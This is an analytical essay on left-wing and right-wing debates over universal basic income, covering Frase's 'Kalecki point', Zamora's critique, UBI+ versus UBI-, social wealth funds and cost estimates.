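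Frase supported the reforms that follow from this, such as universal health care and stronger unions, but did not think society could stop there. Wright's three tests for an alternative are whether it is desirable, whether people can achieve it, and whether it is viable, meaning that it would last, and Frase thought the welfare state failed the third. Following Kalecki's reasoning about full employment, Frase expected secure workers to demand more and more until they threatened the owners' control of the economy, a moment Frase called the "Kalecki point". Owners then attack unions or refuse to invest, and society must either take their property or let them restore their power.

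Jacobin republished a version of the argument as *Social Democracy's Breaking Point* (2016). Its main examples are François Mitterrand's government in France, which tested the limits of the post-war compromise in the 1980s before retreating, and a failed Swedish plan to gradually transfer companies to collective ownership. Frase concluded that socialists should expect their victories to cause a crisis and prepare for it.

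The examples support the claim that owners fight back, but all of them end in retreat. Frase did not describe a case of the left getting past the crisis, or explain in detail what preparation would involve. "Not viable" is also too strong a description of welfare states that have lost ground since the 1980s but still provide pensions and health care. Frase partly allowed for this by arguing that governments can keep a welfare state and control workers in other ways, such as policing, prisons and strict conditions on benefits.

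A basic income generous enough to live on would presumably meet the same resistance long before wage labour disappeared. Alex Gourevitch and the political philosopher Lucas Stanczyk based their objection on this in *The Basic Income Illusion* (2018). They argued that a generous grant would be so expensive that only a powerful working-class movement could force the rich to pay for it. They therefore thought it a mistake for the left to put the grant first in the hope that it would make workers powerful. They wanted socialists to return to the older problem of how to organise a lasting majority of working people.

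Calnitsky replied to Gourevitch and Stanczyk in *Does Basic Income Assume a Can Opener?* (2018). The title comes from a joke about an economist stranded on an island with a can of beans, who proposes to "assume" a can opener. Calnitsky thought the joke fairly summarised their charge that supporters of basic income assume the movement they need, but disagreed with central parts of their essay.

Calnitsky argued in 2017 that a grant builds bargaining power. People who can afford to leave a job can more easily complain about it, and the grant works as a strike fund that never runs out. Fewer people would be desperate enough to take a striker's place. Wright made much the same case, but only on the assumption that the grant is high enough to live on and does not discourage so much work or investment that it becomes unaffordable. Frase's path to communism depends on paid work declining in the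 way Wright assumes it will not.

Employers seem to have taken the danger seriously. *If the Work Requirement Is Strong* (Calnitsky, 2018) examines how business groups in Canada and the United States responded to proposals for a guaranteed income. Some appeared to be in favour, but the groups shared an opposition to universal schemes without conditions. When Congress considered Richard Nixon's Family Assistance Plan in 1970, the National Association of Manufacturers wanted a strong work requirement and asked lawmakers to exclude anyone involved in a labour dispute. This is good evidence that employers expected an unconditional grant to strengthen workers. It also supports Gourevitch and Stanczyk, because employers organised to remove the parts that would have strengthened workers.

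Both sides could be right if workers must be strong to win a generous grant and the grant would then make them stronger. They disagree about whether people can begin with a small one. Calnitsky thinks that even a modest unconditional payment makes workers a little choosier about jobs, and that a programme reaching everyone would become popular enough to grow. People in Dauphin who despised welfare were willing to take Mincome because they saw it as ordinary help for anyone short of money.

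However, a basic income large enough to free people from work would require much higher taxes in the United States. Calnitsky's own minimum for real freedom from work was about $14,000 a person each year, which would have taken roughly a quarter of American GDP in 2017. Total tax revenue was then about 26 percent of GDP, so adding the grant while keeping existing services would have meant nearly doubling taxes. Calnitsky pointed out that Denmark already collected about 51 percent, which suggests that a capitalist economy can bear such taxes. But Denmark also has strong unions, and it built up its taxes over decades.

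The American trial gives some reason to doubt that a smaller payment would start the process by itself. Its recipients got $12,000 a year, not far below Calnitsky's minimum, and Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of their jobs. A universal payment of the same size might do more, because scattered recipients cannot push up wages across a city. Calnitsky also accepts that people might use a grant to leave bad jobs individually instead of organising, and thinks they should have that freedom anyway. That is a strong argument for Exit, but people who leave may not be there to defend the grant when employers try to cut it.

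## Is a basic income a neoliberal policy?

A grant too small to live on might fail to free people from their jobs. The sociologist Daniel Zamora argued in *The Case Against a Basic Income* (Jacobin, December 2017) that it could also help employers pay less. He called UBI "an ideological capitulation" to neoliberalism, the turn since the 1970s towards free markets, weaker unions and a smaller welfare state. Frase, who had argued with Zamora before, answered the article in July 2018.

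### Too small or too expensive

Suppose a person needs $1,500 a month to live. A job that pays $1,200 isn't enough on its own, but it is with a $400 grant, so an employer can offer $1,200 and still find staff. Part of the grant has in effect gone to the employer. Zamora pointed out that the economist George Stigler wanted something like this in 1946, when he proposed abolishing minimum wages and topping up low incomes through a negative income tax, so that people could accept whatever the market paid.

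Wages could also rise. Businesses in Dauphin raised the wages they offered during Mincome, but Mincome was much more generous than a grant of a few hundred dollars, so it is weak evidence here.

This objection would not apply to a grant that people could live on. Zamora thought no existing economy could pay for one without defunding everything else, and quoted the researcher Luke Martinelli: "an affordable UBI is inadequate, and an adequate UBI is unaffordable". Like Gourevitch and Stanczyk, Zamora doubted that a grant could create the power needed to win it, since that much power would already amount to an exit from capitalism.

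Zamora's figures come from four proposals. The British ones are simulations by the think tank Compass.

| Proposal | Monthly payment per adult | Cost according to Zamora | Effect according to Zamora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, replacing means-tested benefits | £292 | not given | Child poverty rises by 10 percent |
| Britain, alongside most benefits | £284 | £170 billion, or 6.5 percent of GDP | Child poverty falls from 16 to 9 percent, working-age poverty from 13.9 to 12 |
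| Belgium, partly replacing benefits | €600 | just over 6 percent of GDP | Most people on benefits gain nothing |
| France, on top of benefits | €1,100 | €871 billion, or 35 percent of GDP | Current taxes could fund only a small part |

Two of the percentages look too low, and correcting them helps Zamora's case. British GDP was about £2 trillion at the time, so £170 billion was more than 8 percent of it. The French total is right for about 66 million people, but it is nearly 38 percent of a GDP of about €2.3 trillion.

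Zamora also compared these sums with the cost of ending poverty, which he put at about 1 percent of GDP in any developed country. This comparison is less fair. *A brief response to Daniel Zamora on basic income* (2017) objects that a programme that only lifts people to the poverty line must take back a euro for every euro they earn below it. A UBI goes to everyone, and many people pay it back in tax. The difference is easier to see with four invented people, a grant of €12,000 a year and a 40 percent tax on earnings to fund it.

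| Earnings | Grant | Tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €12,000 | €0 | +€12,000 |
| €20,000 | €12,000 | €8,000 | +€4,000 |
| €40,000 | €12,000 | €16,000 | −€4,000 |
| €60,000 | €12,000 | €24,000 | −€12,000 |

The grants cost €48,000, or 40 percent of the four people's total earnings, but only €16,000 passes from the two higher earners to the two lower ones. Topping up the first person alone would cost €12,000. If that person found a job paying €10,000, the top-up would fall by €10,000 and they would gain nothing, while with the grant they would keep €6,000 of their pay.

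So Zamora exaggerated when he wrote that ending poverty would take six to thirty-five times less money than a UBI. The 40 percent tax still matters, because everyone would pay it on each extra euro they earn, on top of the taxes that fund schools and hospitals. That would be a lot to add in France, where the state already spends around half of GDP.

### Services before cash

Zamora also argued that a grant lets everyone take part in the market, while free health care or housing shrinks the part of life that the market controls. Zamora therefore thought that even if the money for a grant were available, the left should spend it on free services instead, along with a job guarantee and shorter hours.

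The American economist Barbara Bergmann had already argued in *A Swedish-Style Welfare State Or Basic Income* (2001) that government services should come before a basic income. She defined a "merit good" as something that everyone who can use it should have, and that some people would go without unless the government provided it. Child care was one of her examples. Child care centre places for two small children cost an American family $12,000 to $20,000 a year. Parents who spent a basic income on that would live much worse than their childless neighbours, who could spend theirs on anything. Free child care would remove this difference.

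Bergmann used Sweden's budget to argue that a country could not afford both a Swedish-style welfare state and a basic income. The Swedish government took in 60 percent of GDP and spent it on services, cash benefits and investment. Households spent another 32 percent of GDP out of their own after-tax income. A poverty-line grant for everyone aged 20 to 65 would cost about 15 percent of GDP, and the taxes to pay for it would cut that household share from 32 percent to 17. Households would get the 15 percent back as grants, but they would have much less to gain from working.

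In *Response to Barbara Bergmann*, published in Dissent, Sean Butler accepted that some merit goods should come first but objected that a basic income could replace many existing cash benefits. That would reduce the extra cost but not eliminate it, because most working adults receive no such benefits, and a disabled person whose pension is above the poverty line would lose money if a poverty-line grant replaced it. Bergmann accepted that a country could phase in a basic income as productivity grew, once it had a full welfare state.

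In a passage Frase quoted in 2013, the Swedish sociologist Göran Therborn criticised basic income as a "curious utopia of resignation", meaning that the left had taken it up after losing hope of defending the welfare state or controlling workplaces. Zamora similarly called it a "crisis demand" that gains support as social movements retreat. But Zamora's own history of the idea doesn't fit this well. According to the article, basic income became popular in the mid-1960s, Nixon almost introduced it, and support then declined for decades. Neoliberal governments did most to cut back the welfare state during those same decades.

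In his 2013 reply to Therborn, Frase drew on the literary critic Fredric Jameson, who distinguished a utopian programme for a whole society from a utopian impulse that can appear in modest reforms. Someone may support a basic income because they have given up on larger changes, or because it makes larger changes easier to imagine. This distinction answers the charge that everyone who wants a basic income has given up on larger changes, but it doesn't answer Bergmann's question about what to pay for first.

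### The quarrel over Foucault

In December 2014, Frase and Zamora had disagreed about the value of the old welfare state. The disagreement arose from *Can We Criticize Foucault?*, an interview with Zamora about Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how prisons, asylums and schools control people. Zamora said Foucault had come to see social insurance as another institution that controlled people, and in the late 1970s was attracted to Milton Friedman's negative income tax as an alternative.

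Zamora thought this had helped change governments' aims. Lionel Stoléru, a French presidential adviser whom Foucault met several times, had argued that a market economy could absorb measures against absolute poverty but not strong measures against the gap between rich and poor. A negative income tax sets a minimum income but does not address that gap. In Zamora's view, Foucault shared responsibility for the move from reducing inequality to merely relieving poverty.

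Frase (2014), in *Beyond the Welfare State*, largely accepted this account of Foucault but drew a different lesson from it. The post-war welfare state gave people security, but it subjected claimants to officials and left workers under their bosses. By the 1970s many workers wanted free time and control over their work as well as higher pay. Frase described neoliberalism as partly a "mystified and dishonest representation of the workers' own frustrated desires". Neoliberals promised freedom from the state but said little about freedom from employers. Frase therefore considered restoring the old welfare state too small an aim, and did not think it could last anyway.

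Wildcat strikes, which are held without union authorisation, are some evidence of the discontent. In a 2017 post, Frase noted that American workers held 766 of them in the peak year of 1969 and only 238 in 1975. Many workers were therefore willing to defy both their employers and their unions. But Frase most needed to show that neoliberal politicians won people over by appealing to the same feelings, and the strikes do not establish that.

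In his rejoinder *Foucault's Responsibility*, Zamora (2014) conceded that the welfare state could restrain protest and reproduce conservative family roles. He agreed that socialists should go beyond it, but blamed Foucault for helping to destroy something they could have built on. That answers Frase's complaint that Zamora was unwilling to look beyond a humanised capitalism. By 2017 Zamora and Frase mainly disagreed about whether cash had any place in the next step.

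### Four positions on basic income

In *On the Politics of Basic Income*, Frase (2018) argued that asking whether someone is for or against UBI hides most of the disagreement, because both camps include people on the left and the right. Frase counted Weeks and Gorz as left-wing supporters, and Zamora and Bergmann as left-wing opponents. On the right, the writer Charles Murray supported a basic income. The economic commentator James Pethokoukis thought it an unnecessary expense, and the economist Thomas Sowell objected to separating people's rewards from their contributions.

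Frase then compared the positions in pairs.

| Pair | What they agree on | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right supporters | Society need not revolve around wage labour | Whether a grant should add to the welfare state or replace it |
| Left and right opponents | Waged work is valuable in itself | The left wants better work; the right wants to preserve hierarchy |
| Left supporters and right opponents | A grant would weaken the work ethic, the traditional family and perhaps capitalism | Only the left supporters want this |
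| Right supporters and left opponents | A grant would strengthen the market at the expense of public services and unions | Only the right supporters want this |

Murray belongs with Weeks in the first row because he expected some people to leave paid work and welcomed this, hoping they would volunteer in their communities. The Mincome example in the third row comes from an analysis Frase quoted, which found that couples who stayed together only for the money no longer had to, because each partner could claim separately after a break-up. A feminist can see this as a way out of a bad marriage, while a conservative can see it as a threat to the family. The quotation describes what the rules allowed but doesn't give the number of couples who separated.

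The last two rows usefully separate what people expect from what they want, but readers could mistake them for rival predictions about one policy. Weeks means a grant people can live on, alongside public services. Zamora was mostly describing a small grant, or a large one paid for by cutting services. Weeks's version could weaken employers while Zamora's strengthens them, so both writers could be right.

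Weeks also fits the third row less neatly than Frase suggested. In *Anti/Postwork Feminist Politics and a Case for Basic Income*, Weeks (2020) wrote that a basic income was probably "the only way capitalism will be able to sustain itself" in the near future. Weeks still wanted one because it would give people more power over employers and within families, and more time to fight for further changes.

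### Adding to the welfare state or replacing it

Frase's answer to Zamora depends on which kind of basic income people get. Murray, who wrote *In Our Hands: A Plan to Replace the Welfare State* (2006), wanted to abolish state pensions, public health insurance, food stamps and housing subsidies, among other programmes. The Undercommons, a Los Angeles collective, called this kind of plan UBI-, a basic income that replaces public services and labour protections. They supported UBI+, which adds a basic income to those services and protections.

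In another invented example, two people each receive a grant of $12,000. One is healthy and used no public programmes before. The other is ill and had health insurance and a housing subsidy together worth $15,000. Under UBI-, the healthy person gains $12,000, while the ill person loses those benefits and ends up $3,000 worse off. Under UBI+, both gain $12,000 before tax.

Frase credited Gorz with seeing the danger of UBI- in *Critique of Economic Reason* (1989). Gorz warned that a grant could divide society into people who earn a good living and people whom the state pays because the economy has no place for them. Taxes would link the two groups without creating real solidarity between them. Gorz called this a "palliative policy" that offered no way out of wage-based society. His warning applies more widely than Frase's use of it, because keeping public hospitals open would not bring the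 two groups together. Shorter hours for everyone would do more to unite them, since the available work could be spread among more people.

UBI+ answers the objection that a grant would replace services. But it is harder to fund than Murray's plan, because Frase can't use money saved by closing programmes. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, an American research institute, calculated in *Universal Basic Income May Sound Attractive* that paying everyone in the United States $10,000 a year would cost more than $3 trillion, close to all the tax the federal government collects. Like Zamora's figures, this doesn't subtract what people would pay back in tax. Even so, anyone proposing it has to say which taxes would rise and by how much. Frase's 2018 post gives neither a budget nor the size of the grant.

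### Could public ownership pay for it?

Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project, an American think tank, replied to Zamora with a plan that did not rely on taxes. The government would build a social wealth fund, a publicly owned collection of shares and other assets, and pay everyone an equal dividend from the returns. About 30 percent of national income goes to the owners of capital. If the fund owned all of the country's capital, it could pay each person about 30 percent of average income, or about 15 percent if it owned half.

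If average income were $50,000, a fund that owned all capital would pay $15,000 a year, and one that owned half would pay $7,500. To pay the roughly $14,000 that Calnitsky thought people needed for real freedom from work, the fund would have to own about 93 percent of all capital. Even that estimate is optimistic, because companies reinvest part of their profits and governments already tax profits to pay for services. Bruenig did not explain in the reply how the state would acquire the assets. Buying them would be very expensive, and owners would presumably resist handing them over for less than they are worth.

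A smaller fund is easier to imagine, since Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue since the 1980s, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Bruenig therefore shows that a government could pay some basic income without cutting services or raising taxes on wages. But Zamora expected small payments like this to hold wages down.

Bruenig argued more successfully against the claim that cash is the opposite of decommodification. Zamora had praised social security and unemployment insurance for limiting the power of the market, yet both give people money to spend in shops, as a basic income does. Bruenig also pointed out that Britain's National Health Service hires its staff and buys its buildings on the market, and is outside the market only for patients, who pay nothing.

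The two sides used "decommodification" differently. Zamora and Bruenig were mostly asking whether people have to buy a good, while Frase, following Esping-Andersen, asked whether people have to sell their labour. Free hospitals remove the need to buy treatment and also reduce the need to sell labour, since a sick person no longer needs a job to pay for care. With a basic income, people still have to buy goods, but a large enough grant can reduce their need to sell labour more than any single free service, because someone with free health care still has to pay for food.

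### The risk of starting small

Weeks's 2020 article gives the left-wing case for cash that Frase's post only sketches. With public services, someone else usually decides what people need. In the 1960s and 1970s the National Welfare Rights Organization, a movement led by American welfare recipients, demanded a basic income and fought officials who tried to control recipients' spending with vouchers. Weeks wanted services too, but thought that services alone could leave people under that kind of supervision.

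This history also complicates the idea that basic income is neoliberal in origin. Zamora and Jäger (2019), in *Historicizing Basic Income*, traced basic income to a shift in thinking that by the mid-1960s had made cash transfers, more than collective provision, the main tool of redistribution. Weeks accepted that one lineage runs through Friedman and Murray, but traced another through welfare activists, Martin Luther King and the Black Panther Party. Both histories are real, but neither shows how a particular grant would affect wages.

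Weeks took the problem of size more seriously. A government would probably introduce a basic income in stages, and might begin with an amount so low that it subsidised bad employers. Weeks called this "the most potentially devastating critique" of the demand, and could not rule out that outcome. Weeks hoped that a movement could win a small grant and then enlarge it, as Americans did with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which at first excluded many workers. Weeks judged the risk worth taking because so many people could not meet their basic needs. That is reasonable in a country with a weak welfare state, but less so in Sweden, where people have more services to lose.

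### How Frase's view changed

Frase's support for basic income had become more conditional by 2018. In 2013 Frase presented the grant as a possible road to communism, while admitting that this account left out a lot. In a 2018 post, Frase still supported UBI for post-work and feminist reasons, but wrote that their sense of its political significance had "shifted considerably". As more people on the right took up the idea, Frase thought it increasingly important to demand UBI together with expanded services, and warned against treating it as "one weird trick" that could settle every political conflict. The post was still the newest entry in the work section of Frase's website in July 2026, so it is best read as Frase's view in 2018.

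Technology executives were among the supporters who worried Frase. Peter and Riemer (2018), in *What's up with universal basic income?*, listed Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as advocates, alongside Richard Nixon and Desmond Tutu. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for president in 2020, brought the idea to a much larger audience by proposing $1,000 a month for every adult citizen. His plan fell between UBI+ and UBI-, because people on some existing benefits would have had to choose between those benefits and the cash.

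More recent proposals are often vaguer. Musk has predicted a "universal high income" in place of a basic one. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested to the news site Axios that AI companies might give up about 3 percent of their revenue for the government to redistribute. Even if those companies took in $1 trillion a year, 3 percent would come to less than $90 for each American. Unlike Murray's plan, such a levy would not require cuts to services, but the payments would be far too small to let anyone leave a job.

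In the interview *Backing for Universal Basic Income Is Growing*, the economist Nancy Folbre argued that employers currently have so much more power than workers that the obstacles to a fully progressive basic income are enormous. Executives' support may make a grant more likely, but it does not give workers any more say over its size or which services it replaces.
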